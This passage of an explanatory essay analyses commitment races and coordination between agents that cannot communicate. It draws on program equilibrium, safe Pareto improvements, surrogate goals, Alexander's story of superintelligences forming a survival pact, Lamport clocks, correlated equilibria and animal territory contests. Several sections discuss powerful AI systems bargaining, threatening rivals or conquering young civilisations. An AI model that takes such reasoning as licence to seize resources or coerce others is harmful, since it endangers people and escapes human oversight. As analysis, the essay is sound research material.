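| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

A small mistake about what the other will demand now leads to only a small loss. Without the extra penalty, nothing would discourage greed. If k is zero and Alice demands 60% while Bob demands 50%, she gets 50%, the same as if she had demanded 50%, and he gets only 40%. With k = 1/2, she gets 40% and he gets 30%, so she would have done better to demand 50%.

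This works well if both agents have roughly the same idea of a fair division. If their ideas are far apart, they still destroy most of what they were dividing. Isolated agents would also have to carry out the penalties at home, on things the other cares about, and guess how large the penalties should be, because neither would know what the other had done.

### Commitments that depend on each other

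Contracts don't usually start a race to sign. Each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other party's commitment to honour it, so nobody loses by signing second. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* uses contracts as an example of an effective conditional commitment. It also mentions sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. These promises can make it best for every seller to charge what a monopolist would, at their customers' expense.

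Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made such commitments precise by having the players submit computer programs that play for them and can read each other's files. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other file is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies then cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by changing. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

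A similar program for Chicken swerves if the other file is identical and otherwise goes straight. Two copies both swerve and get 3 each, while a player who submits something else gets at most 2. So both drivers swerving is an equilibrium here, unlike in ordinary Chicken. Neither player has to commit first, because a computer can compare the two files in either order.

The weakness of these programs is that they require an exact copy. If Bob's file had one extra space, the two programs would not recognize each other as copies and would crash. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of checking for an exact copy, and so treat opponents that act the same way alike.

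Conditional programs also don't determine which bargain the players reach. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for them, similar to the one for repeated games. In Chicken, the players could submit programs that give each of them 3, or programs that give Alice nearly 4 and Bob just over 2. So they still have to agree on which programs to use.

Permanently isolated agents have a more basic difficulty, because no computer can hold both of their files. With Tennenholtz's programs, Alice would have to reproduce Bob's file exactly without seeing it. If her program responds to what his does rather than how it is written, she needs less detail, but she still has to predict its behavior correctly.

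There is a little evidence about how existing AI systems handle this. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) presents research on interactions in which agents influence each other without communicating or otherwise acting on each other causally. A commenter on the post says some recent language models think about acausal decision theories in games, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. The commenter warns that a model that merely expects different models to reason as it does may be exploited, and sees some evidence that GPT-5, the post's main example, is vulnerable to this, though this is the commenter's judgement and not a measured result. An agent inclined to cooperate with others like itself may not be able to tell which others are like it.

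### Making the crash cheaper

Agents who can't agree on who should yield may still agree that a crash is bad for both. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agenda is about conflict between powerful AI systems. In one example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so each finds out too late that the demands are incompatible.

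The agents could agree beforehand to make the same demands they would have made anyway, but to simulate any resulting war and honour the simulated outcome instead of fighting. They wouldn't need to agree on what is fair, because the agreement doesn't specify what either of them should demand.

Suppose two drivers playing Chicken toss a fair coin whenever both choose to go straight, and the loser swerves. In that case each gets 3 on average, instead of the 0 they would get from crashing. If each driver still chooses to go straight with probability 1/3, each driver's expected payoff rises from 8/3 to 3.

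But once a crash is harmless, Alice may be tempted to go straight every time. If Bob still goes straight only a third of the time, she would get 11/3 on average and he would get 7/3, which is less than he had before the agreement. If he expects this, he will refuse to take part. The agenda therefore discusses a condition called participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined. The agents might also favour incompatible safe improvements, which would give them a new bargaining problem.

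In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to join. According to the agenda, their results assume that the agents commit independently of each other, and it isn't yet clear exactly what changes if one agent can announce its commitment first and influence the other's. Independence is an unusually good assumption for isolated agents, since neither can announce anything. But the results also assume that the agents can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and isolated agents can't verify even the actual ones. They would also have to run the same simulated war in two places and get the same winner.

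The agenda's other main example is a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice fears that somebody will threaten to destroy concert halls. She builds a successor that hates losing the halls, but hates seeing a certain meaningless number carved into a rock slightly more. Anyone who wants concessions from the successor now does better by threatening to carve the number. The successor gives in as often as it would have before, so the threatener loses nothing, and if somebody carries out the threat, only a rock is damaged.

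Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that has already fixed its demands could be reckless with a goal it had invented to absorb the consequences. It would therefore be important for Alice to adopt the surrogate goal before fixing her demands. Both events belong to her own history, so their order is definite however isolated she is, and another agent could take it into account without knowing when either happened.

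## Does it matter who is older if nobody knows who is?

Agents in a commitment race try to be first, but the AI in Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* assumes it is late. The AI, called 9-tsiak, wakes up when the universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so it thinks that an older superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) almost certainly exists and will destroy it when they meet. It simulates this rival to negotiate a surrender. The simulated rival replies that it was afraid too when it woke, because it had the same reasons to think that somebody else was older.

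Without the plot, the argument goes like this:

1. A new superintelligence has to assume that an older one exists.
2. The older one will be much stronger and, without an agreement, will destroy the newer one.
3. The older one had the same evidence when it woke, and so the same fear.
4. While neither knows which of them is stronger, both gain from a pact in which the stronger spares the weaker.
5. Each can work out that the other would accept this pact, so both should join and keep it.

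The rival's second demand is that 9-tsiak also spare civilisations that have not yet built a superintelligence. This needs a separate defence, because agents that don't exist can't fear or offer anything.

The agents in the story are isolated only until they meet. Permanently isolated agents could never destroy each other, so neither would need the other's mercy.

### The chance of being first

If N agents know nothing that distinguishes their positions, each has a 1/N chance of being first. With a thousand agents, each should be 99.9% sure that it isn't first, and 999 of them will be right.

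But an agent usually knows something about its position. A reader of the story called Eponymous pointed out that a superintelligence born early in the universe's history is more likely to be the oldest. For example, suppose that N superintelligences wake at independent random times spread evenly over 20 billion years. One that wakes when a fraction f of this period has passed is first only if all the others wake later, which has probability

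(1 − f)^(N − 1).

The average of this over all waking times is 1/N, as before. With two agents, however, one that wakes in year 2 billion has a 90% chance of being first, compared with 10% for one that wakes in year 18 billion. If both wake around year 2 billion, each could reasonably be 90% sure that it was first.

An empty sky suggests that no older agent is nearby, but this evidence is weaker if older agents might be hiding. In the story, members of the pact hide from younger civilisations, which is how Alexander explains why no aliens have visited Earth.

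### When the pact pays

Suppose that two agents are equally likely to be the stronger, and that the stronger takes everything unless they have a pact to split it equally. If an agent values resources in proportion to their quantity, an even chance of everything is worth the same to it as a certain half, so it gains nothing from the pact. Another reader, aphyer, noted that such an agent would rather have a 50.001% chance of everything than a certain half.

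The pact therefore needs some other source of gain, such as these:

| What the agent values | Without the pact | With the pact |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, in proportion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resources, in proportion, if fighting destroys a fifth of them | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The square root of its share | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Having 1% of the resources, and nothing beyond that | 0.5 | 1 |

With N agents and square-root value, the pact raises each agent's expected value from 1/N to 1/√N. For a hundred agents, each one's expected value would rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

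A much less generous pact can also be worthwhile. Suppose the stronger agent keeps 99 star systems out of 100 and leaves the weaker one its home system. With square-root value, each expects (√0.99 + √0.01)/2, or about 0.55. This gives them 23% of what they would gain from an even split, although the stronger agent gives up only one system.

The gain also depends on how bad it is to lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals that are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In one example, one agent will get 100 units and the other 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. If each agent values units by their square root, this gamble is worth as much as a certain 56.25 units, so agreeing to take 62.5 each is only a modest improvement. In another example, the United States and China are equally likely to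 win control of 10,000 units through advanced AI, and the loser is left with 1. If they care about the order of magnitude of what they control, the gamble is worth 100 units to each, while an even split gives each 5,000.

These are choices behind a partial veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked what arrangements people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Harsanyi's choosers maximise their expected value, so if value is proportional to resources, they are indifferent between an even split and one agent getting everything. Rawls's choosers make the worst position as good as possible, so they always prefer the even split, which gives the weaker agent half instead of nothing.

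Some agents in the story agree on what Alexander calls a values handshake, in which both adopt an average of their two sets of goals. Suppose Alice wants concert halls and Bob wants canals, but her region suits canals and his suits concert halls. In each region, one unit of resources makes two of what the region suits or one of the other. With 10 units each, they make 10 halls and 10 canals in total if each pursues their own goal, and 20 of each if both adopt the average goal.

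If Alice averages her goals equally with those of ten new partners in turn, her original goal keeps only 1/1,024 of the weight. Even if each partner brings as many resources as she started with, her goal ends up with about 1% of the resources it had before. Weighting the average by resources avoids this loss. But no average helps two agents if one wants to create exactly what the other wants to eliminate.

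The fifth step also has a problem, because 9-tsiak negotiates with a model it built itself. A reader called rahien.din objected that the model may only reflect 9-tsiak's own assumptions. A real older agent might value resources in proportion, or might have worked out from its early date that it was probably first.

### Older or stronger?

Alexander illustrates the fear with two star systems, Alice's and Bob's, which are so far apart that light takes 1,000 years to travel between them. When a superintelligence arises in Alice's system and sees no rival, one may still have arisen in Bob's within the last 1,000 years. If it had arisen earlier, its light would already have reached Alice's system.

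The two awakenings she worries about are therefore always spacelike separated, so observers can disagree about their order. A rival that is older in one frame and younger in another can't be dangerous just because it is older.

An agent is dangerous to another if it is stronger when they meet. All observers agree on how many ships each side brings to a meeting and which side wins. They also agree on how old each agent is at that point, although those ages depend on who travelled. The pact in the story is a promise by whichever agent turns out to be stronger, so neither needs to know who is older.

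Age may still be a sign of strength. 9-tsiak assumes that a head start of even a few days gives an invincible advantage. A reader called Jules replied that a superintelligence would soon run out of easy improvements and then grow only as fast as it could reach new resources, so its location would matter more than its age.

Suppose Alice and Bob spread in all directions at almost the speed of light from stars 1,000 light-years apart, and Alice starts 100 years earlier by the stars' clocks. Their frontiers meet 550 light-years from her star and 450 from his, so she has about 1.8 times as much space as he does, or (550/450)³. But if his region has twice as many stars per cubic light-year, he has more stars. A head start of ten days would give her less than 0.02% more space. 9-tsiak's fear therefore makes sense only if technology keeps improving much faster than territory grows.

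The advantage of being stronger depends on how easy it is to attack. Luke Perrin, another reader, suggested that if attacking is easy, even the weaker side can destroy almost everything, so the two should split resources about equally. If attacking is hard, the weaker side can threaten to destroy only what is in its own territory, so it gets less. If nobody can destroy a star's energy quickly, the weaker side can't make that threat either. When attacking is easy, then, the weaker side can get good terms without any pact.

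### When an agent learns that it is first

Suppose Alice joins the pact and then learns that she is first and stronger. With square-root value, she gets 0.71 by keeping the pact and 1 by breaking it. An agent that updates on what it learns and chooses what is best from then on will break it. Bob can foresee this, so her promise was never worth anything to him.

Weaker evidence is less of an obstacle to a deal. If Alice has a probability p of being stronger, the gamble is worth p to her, and she prefers any certain share above p². She accepts an even split until p reaches 0.71. At p = 0.9 she wants more than 81%. If Bob agrees with her estimate, he accepts anything above 1%, so they can still reach a deal. But if both woke early and each is 90% sure of being stronger, they can't reach a deal, because each wants more than 81%.

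Forethought calculates how the gains shrink in the example of the two countries. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after giving each side as much as its gamble is worth:

| Chance that the favourite wins | Surplus |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose each side is equally likely to be first, and both are about to receive a report that will make one of them, nobody knows which, 90% likely to be first. They should expect the report to destroy more than a third of the surplus. This is odd, because a rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), agents who follow that theory avoid the problem by always acting as they would have committed to act beforehand. Such an agent could still keep the pact after learning that it was first.

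Two thought experiments help in judging whether it is reasonable for Alice to act that way. In one, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Paul Ekman leaves a selfish traveller in the desert because the traveller would not have paid for the ride. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a causal reasoner would be left there too.

The pact resembles this case if Bob does something for Alice in advance. 9-tsiak threatens to build weapons that would make whole regions of space useless. If Bob doesn't build such weapons because he predicts Alice will spare him, she is like a traveller who has had the ride and now has to pay for it.

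If Bob has nothing to offer or withhold, the pact is more like Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the source of the coin toss that updateless agents handle well. In Nesov's version, the price is still $100 but the prize is higher, at $10,000. The predictor, Omega, mentions the game only after you have lost the toss, so you have no chance to commit beforehand.

Alice loses 0.29 by keeping the pact when she is stronger, but would have gained 0.71 if she had been weaker, so the pact is worth 0.21 to her on average. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to her and fighting wastes nothing, the possible loss and gain are both 0.5, so even an updateless agent has no reason to join.

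Joining the pact also makes sense for her only if enough stronger agents keep it. If a stronger agent would keep it with probability q, and nobody spares outsiders, a policy of keeping it is worth 0.71(1 + q)/2, while staying outside is worth 0.5. She should therefore join only if q is above about 41%.

One commenter on Nesov's post argued that any agent that refused to pay would rewrite itself to pay in such situations. Another replied that an agent can only commit before the coin lands, and the calculation is different afterwards. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, accepts that an agent should turn itself into one that pays if it thinks of the problem in time. But if it first thinks of the problem when it hears the result, he sees no profit in paying.

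On this view Alice has a good reason to join, since she can consider the pact before she learns whether she is first. But she may have very little time to do so. Armstrong adds that if a deal depends on whether 17 × 19 = 323, an agent should check the arithmetic instead of committing while it is still unsure. 9-tsiak can look up the age of the universe milliseconds after waking and learn something about its chances of being first.

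The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the mugging, which commenters call the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. In a single meeting, only the stronger agent has to give anything up. But an agent that expects many meetings may be stronger in some and weaker in others, so it could benefit from the pact as well as make concessions under it.

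Parfit himself thought it could be rational to become trustworthy and still irrational to keep a particular promise. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he argued against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. Parfit imagines sharing a desert island with someone who carries out threats. To avoid becoming this person's slave, he makes himself ignore all threats. In a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier's original view implies that it is rational to refuse and die. Parfit thinks this is absurd, even though it was rational to acquire the disposition.

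If Parfit is right, Alice may have good reason to bind herself to the pact and no good reason to keep it if the binding fails. The binding would then have to be physical. Forethought suggests building AI systems that enforce a deal even against the side that built them, building an enforcer jointly, or growing in step so that no single betrayal is decisive. Two agents 1,000 light-years apart can't build anything together, so each can bind only itself until they meet. Each would also learn of a betrayal at least 1,000 years late.

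### Agents that do not exist yet

The second demand is harder to defend. The simulated rival threatens that, if it exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that would have wiped out its creators had the rival never existed. 9-tsiak objects that by then the rival will already exist, so it will have no reason to carry out the threat. The rival replies that it will act as if its choices could determine whether it ever exists, and cites Parfit's hitchhiker.

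Parfit's traveller exists before he gets the ride and benefits from the driver's prediction. An agent already exists when it considers the second demand, so accepting the demand can't bring it any such benefit. As Armstrong puts it, "never-existence insurance always arrives too late." Loquat, a reader of the story, concluded that an AI might do best to make peace with existing rivals and conquer any civilisation that could build new ones. The threat can't deter this policy if it succeeds, because nobody is left to carry out the threat.

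Even an agent that wanted to honour the demand would face incompatible demands from other possible agents. In the story, the rival insists that nobody may influence its creators, for example by starting a new religion among them. A reader, Seth, replied that the influenced civilisation might build a different AI, which would exist only because of the interference and could just as reasonably demand it. A commenter on the counterfactual mugging invented No-mega, a being that pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%.

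Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent that cares about worlds in which it never existed might make such a deal as a form of acausal trade. It might also comply if many existing agents enforced the rule. Suppose that conquering a young civilisation would give Alice 1% more resources, and that she values resources in proportion to their amount. A chance of just over 1% that a stronger enforcer would later destroy her for it would be enough to deter her. But the enforcers would need their own reason to fight a war that would use up many of their resources for agents that never existed. They might have one if they expected the conqueror to attack them next.

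## Can a shared rule decide who is first where no fact does?

Two civilisations without a common date could settle their conflict if they shared a rule that led both to pick the same one as first. Drivers who give way to the right use a rule like this, and they don't need to know who reached the junction first. Engineers also use such rules when several computers have to agree on an order of events without a common clock.

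### Lamport's counters

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considers processes, such as computers in different cities, that communicate only by sending messages. He says that one event "happened before" another in any of these cases:

- Both events belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in it.
- The first event is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
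- A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In a later note on the paper, Lamport traces the idea to special relativity, in which one event precedes another only if the first could affect the second. But he counts only messages that processes actually send, so events on two computers on the same desk are concurrent as long as the computers exchange nothing.

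To order concurrent events as well, each process keeps a counter. In a simple version of the method, the process adds 1 to its counter before each event and attaches the result to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the message's. Every process then orders events by number and breaks ties with a fixed list of the processes.

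For example, suppose that Alice's, Bob's and Carol's computers all start at 0, that ties go in alphabetical order, and that the computers send three messages:

| Event | Counter |
|---|---|
| Alice's computer sends message 1 to Bob's | 1 |
| Bob's computer saves a file | 1 |
| Carol's computer saves a file | 1 |
| Alice's computer saves a file | 2 |
| Bob's computer receives message 1 | max(1, 1) + 1 = 2 |
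| Bob's computer sends message 2 to Carol's | 3 |
| Carol's computer receives message 2 | max(1, 3) + 1 = 4 |
| Carol's computer sends message 3 to Alice's | 5 |
| Alice's computer receives message 3 | max(2, 5) + 1 = 6 |

In the list, each message leaves before it arrives, as it should. Much of the remaining order is arbitrary. Bob's file comes before Carol's only because B comes before C in the alphabet. If Alice's counter went up in threes, her file would get a 6 and Bob's computer would send message 2 at 5, so those two events would swap places. Lamport points out that many complete lists are possible, and that the events themselves determine only which happened before which.

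The computers can use the list to share something that only one can use at a time, such as a printer. Each sends its requests to all the others. It prints when its own request is at the top of the list and it has heard enough from every other computer to rule out an earlier request still on its way. This gives all the computers the same answer about who goes first, without establishing who really asked first.

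The order a shared rule produces can be wrong. Suppose someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The rule may give the friend's later request the lower number, and so rank it first, because the computers have no record of the call. Permanently isolated agents don't have this problem, because they can't communicate by any route. Any list that keeps each civilisation's own history in order is consistent with everything that happened.

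Neither Alice nor Bob could ever see the list. Without messages, Alice's counter records only how much has happened to her, and she can't compare it with Bob's. If they followed the printer rule, each would wait forever to hear from the other. Lamport notes that even among connected computers, one silent process can halt the whole system.

The tie-break is more promising, because a rule such as "Alice before Bob" would settle every dispute without counters. Agents who were once in contact could agree on it before they parted. But agents who have never met have no names for each other, and each would presumably rank itself first.

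### A signal that names the driver

Suppose Alice and Bob each see a traffic light before they play Chicken. One light is green and the other is red, with an even chance of each arrangement. If both obey, the driver with the green light goes straight and the other swerves. Neither has a reason to disobey, since both arrangements lead to an equilibrium of the original game. They never crash, and each driver gets 3 on average, compared with 8/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

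This is a correlated equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the original game with signals added. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann 1974) introduced the idea. One of its examples includes a version of Chicken in which two swerving drivers get 6 each, a lone swerver gets 2, and the driver who goes straight past one gets 7. A device picks A, B or C at random. It tells Alice only whether it picked A, and she goes straight if it did. It tells Bob only whether it picked C, and he goes straight if it did. If it picked B, both swerve. Each driver expects 5, compared with 4.5 from the traffic light, so it can help if neither driver knows exactly what the other has seen.

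Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies': Back to the roots*, review laboratory experiments on how people respond to such signals. In a 2010 experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich using the game Chicken, players followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest to follow if the other player did too, and 53% of those that weren't.

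Nobody has to send the signal. As Forges and Ray explain, Aumann's original paper has no explicit mediator. The players only have to observe outside events that are correlated in the right way. Isolated agents might therefore get a signal from their common past.

For example, suppose a spinning galaxy lies halfway between two civilisations. Its light has only half as far to travel, so it could reach both even if they are too far apart ever to affect each other. One civilisation sees the galaxy turn clockwise, and the other sees it turn anticlockwise. If both follow the rule "whoever sees it turn clockwise goes straight", one will go straight and the other will give way.

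They would still have to pick the same galaxy, out of billions, and the same direction. If Alice thinks clockwise wins and Bob thinks anticlockwise wins, they either both go straight or both swerve. If they agree on the galaxy but each chooses a direction by tossing a coin, they crash a quarter of the time and get 2.25 on average, which is worse than having no signal.

Reasoning alike could help two near-copies agree on the rule, since they would probably find the same galaxy and direction obvious, if any are. But they can't work out by reasoning alone which one goes straight, because exact copies with the same information make the same choice. To settle that, they need something that looks different from their two positions, and each has to know how it looks from the other's.

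The cosmic date of a claim fails this test, because Alice knows her own date but not Bob's. Forges and Ray describe a theorem of Aumann's that limits what such a date can achieve. If each player relies only on events about which the other has no information, and the players agree on the probabilities, they can get only the payoffs of the original game's Nash equilibria. Suppose the two dates are independent and each civilisation goes straight if its claim falls in the earliest third of the likely dates. This is the mixed equilibrium with a date in place of a die, and it gives each of them an expected payoff of 8/3.

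### Owners and intruders

Animals can't agree on a rule in advance, but natural selection might give them one. In *The logic of asymmetric contests* (1976), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker suggested that animals could settle a dispute over territory by a strategy they called Bourgeois, in which the owner fights and the intruder retreats.

Grafen (1987) sets out the model in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. Let V be the value of the territory and C the cost of losing a fight. If both animals fight, each is equally likely to win and has an expected payoff of (V − C)/2. If only one fights, it gets V and the other gets 0. If neither fights, each has an expected payoff of V/2. With V = 2 and C = 6, these payoffs are −2, 2, 0 and 1. Adding 2 to each gives 0, 4, 2 and 3, the payoffs in Alice and Bob's game of Chicken.

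Suppose that nearly every animal in a population plays Bourgeois. An owner does best to fight, because the intruder will retreat. An intruder would get (V − C)/2 by fighting and 0 by retreating, so it does best to retreat if V is less than C. No other strategy can then spread. The owner doesn't have to be stronger or care more about the territory, since ownership works as an arbitrary signal, like the green light. But the same calculation supports the opposite rule, in which intruders always win.

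The most famous evidence comes from speckled wood butterflies, which Nick Davies studied near Oxford in 1976 and wrote about in 1978. Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the work in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Males defend patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they look for females. When another male flies in, the two spiral upwards for a few seconds, and then the intruder leaves. Davies described this in human terms, with the owner saying "I was first here" and the intruder apologising.

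Davies netted male butterflies that owned patches and waited for other males to take over. When he released the original owners, the newcomers won every time, even after only a minute or two on a patch the original owner had held for hours. So being first couldn't have meant arriving earliest. If the butterflies followed a rule, it favoured whichever male had settled there since the patch was last empty. Two civilisations with the rule "first goes straight" would similarly have to choose a starting point, such as the first claim, the first writing or the first life.

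Davies then tried to slip a second male into an occupied patch without either male noticing the other, and managed it only five times. When the two males met, neither backed down quickly as an intruder would, and the fight escalated. He compared it to two drivers arguing over the same parking space. Each male had apparently settled in as the owner, so the usual difference between owner and intruder was gone.

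### Did the butterflies really follow a rule?

Other biologists have challenged this interpretation. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots. The fights averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days, and later ones were shorter. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, reports that returning owners in Sweden fought long battles and usually won. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, manipulated contests in two populations and concluded that the species does not use residency as an arbitrary cue.

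Time in a territory may change how hard an animal fights. A Bug Blog (2011) describes an experiment by Martin Bergman, Martin Olofsson and Christer Wiklund in which males that had spent time in a sunspot fought for longer and were more likely to win, even if they had started out subordinate. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds and released them after replacements had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to keep it. An arbitrary "owner wins" rule would more naturally produce a sudden switch in who wins than this gradual change.

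Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly. He told Sridhar that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability, and that intruders probably left quickly because another patch would soon be free. He also regrets not filming the five escalated fights or recording who won them. Those fights are suggestive but weak evidence that animals use "first" as a pure convention, because two males who both treat a patch as theirs may fight hard whether they are following a rule or have each come to value the patch.

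Grafen objects more generally that a rule is unlikely to last if it creates animals that always lose. Suppose animals can breed only in a territory, territories last a long time, and vacant ones are rare. An intruder that respects ownership will probably never breed, so it has little to lose by fighting. In the model, C falls towards 0, and intruders do better by fighting once C is below V. Sunspots avoid this problem because they come and go, so a male without one now may have one in two hours.

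By contrast, Grafen thinks a rule favouring older animals could last. Young animals lose at first, but if they avoid injury they will eventually be the older ones. A rule favouring the young would fail, because an old animal can never become young and so has no reason to hold back.

A civilisation that comes second to one rival might come first in its dealings with others, so it could gain overall from a rule that gives priority to whoever is first. But if it has only that one rival, or comes after all its rivals, waiting won't improve its position. It would then have reason to respect the rule only if losing each dispute still left it with more than a fight would. Alice and Bob's payoffs meet this condition, since the driver who swerves gets 2 and a crash gives 0.

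### The cost of a mistaken claim

Now suppose that Alice and Bob both accept the rule "first goes straight", and that one of them really is first by whatever standard the rule uses. Each misjudges the order with probability e, independently of the other. There are four possibilities:

| Who is right | Probability | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − e)² | The first goes straight, the second swerves | 3 |
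| Neither | e² | The second goes straight, the first swerves | 3 |
| Only the second | e(1 − e) | Both swerve | 3 |
| Only the first | e(1 − e) | They crash | 0 |

The average payoff is therefore 3(1 − e(1 − e)), or

3(1 − e + e²).

This average is above the mixed equilibrium's 8/3 only if e is below about 0.13. When e is about 0.13, the rule causes a crash one time in nine, as the mixed equilibrium does. The average is 2.86 if e is 0.05, and 2.25 if e is 0.5, which means each agent is guessing.

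The numbers are illustrative, and the limit depends heavily on how bad a crash is. If a crash gave each driver −97, the rule would be an improvement only if each driver misjudged the order less often than about once in 10,000 times.

A bad rule may also be hard to give up. When Alice thinks she is first, the probability that Bob goes straight is 2e(1 − e), assuming each was equally likely to be first. She should go straight if this is below 1/3, which is true until e reaches about 0.21. When she thinks she is second, she should always swerve. So if e is between 0.13 and 0.21, each does best to follow the rule as long as the other does, even though both would be better off in the mixed equilibrium.

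Real mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. If both civilisations tend to overestimate their own age, crashes are more common. Suppose whoever is first always knows it, while whoever is second wrongly claims to be first with probability e. They then crash with probability e, and the rule helps only if e is below 1/9. If both always think they were first, they always crash.

A more cautious rule would be "go straight only if you are certain that you are first". As long as nobody is wrongly certain, this rule never causes a crash, and the average payoff stays at 3. It also gives an uncertain agent enough reason to swerve if whoever is first knows it at least half the time. If they know it less often, the uncertain agent should expect the other to swerve too, and would do better to go straight. Permanently isolated civilisations could hardly ever be certain, because only an exceptionally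 early date would rule out an earlier civilisation elsewhere.

### A shared record of commitments

People who can exchange messages could reduce these mistakes by keeping a record of their commitments. *Boomerang*, a proposal on LessWrong, would use such a record to prevent some commitment races from ending in disaster. It relies on a system that publishes commitments and reaches agreement on when each one appeared, which might be a powerful international body or a computer network with a shared public ledger, such as Ethereum.

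Under the proposal, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before then, its maker sends the system a sealed decision to keep or cancel it, and opens the seal after the delay. A later commitment can depend on what happens to an earlier one, but not the reverse. The proposal also lets anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, to stop people from revealing their decisions early.

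In the proposal's example, two drivers play Chicken with a one-minute communication delay. Alice commits to going straight after one second. Bob hasn't noticed, so he makes the same commitment a second later. Normally, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob learns that he was second and sends a sealed decision to cancel if Alice doesn't. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob's lapses and he swerves.

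A further rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if whoever makes the later one allows it. In the example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and a driver who swerves gets −20. Bob offers to stop if Alice does, to declare publicly that she is the braver driver, and to pay her 1. She gets 11 and he gets −1, so both do better than if he had swerved.

The record needn't reflect an objective order. Suppose two people on opposite sides of the Earth publish commitments a hundredth of a second apart by the network's clock. Light would take about four hundredths of a second to travel between them, even straight through the planet, so observers could disagree about which commitment came first. The protocol would still work, because both people accept the network's list. Like Lamport's counters, the protocol gives everybody an order they can use, even though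 that order may be arbitrary.

One commenter on *Boomerang* objected that Alice would do better to make an irrevocable commitment somewhere else, and that a promise she can cancel is not a commitment. Another replied that she loses nothing by waiting, because her commitment becomes final before Bob's does and he can't force her to cancel it. This is a good answer if Bob backs down when he learns that he was second. But he might go straight anyway, to try to frighten her into cancelling or to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

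Both drivers must also prefer the shared system to any faster way of binding themselves. The proposal calls this its hardest requirement and suggests penalising people who commit elsewhere, but each participant would rather someone else did the penalising. Participants could also cheat by announcing a decision and paying a trusted third party to seal it, which would make the decision believable before the deadline. The initial race also remains, because whoever gets onto the record first still has the advantage.

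The delay has to be long enough for news of one commitment to reach the other party and for a reply to reach the record. An hour would be enough for Earth and Mars. Two civilisations 1,000 light-years apart would need at least 1,000 years, even with the record kept halfway between them. For permanently isolated civilisations, no delay is long enough. Each could imagine a record and agree to be bound by it, but would have to guess the time recorded for the other's commitment.
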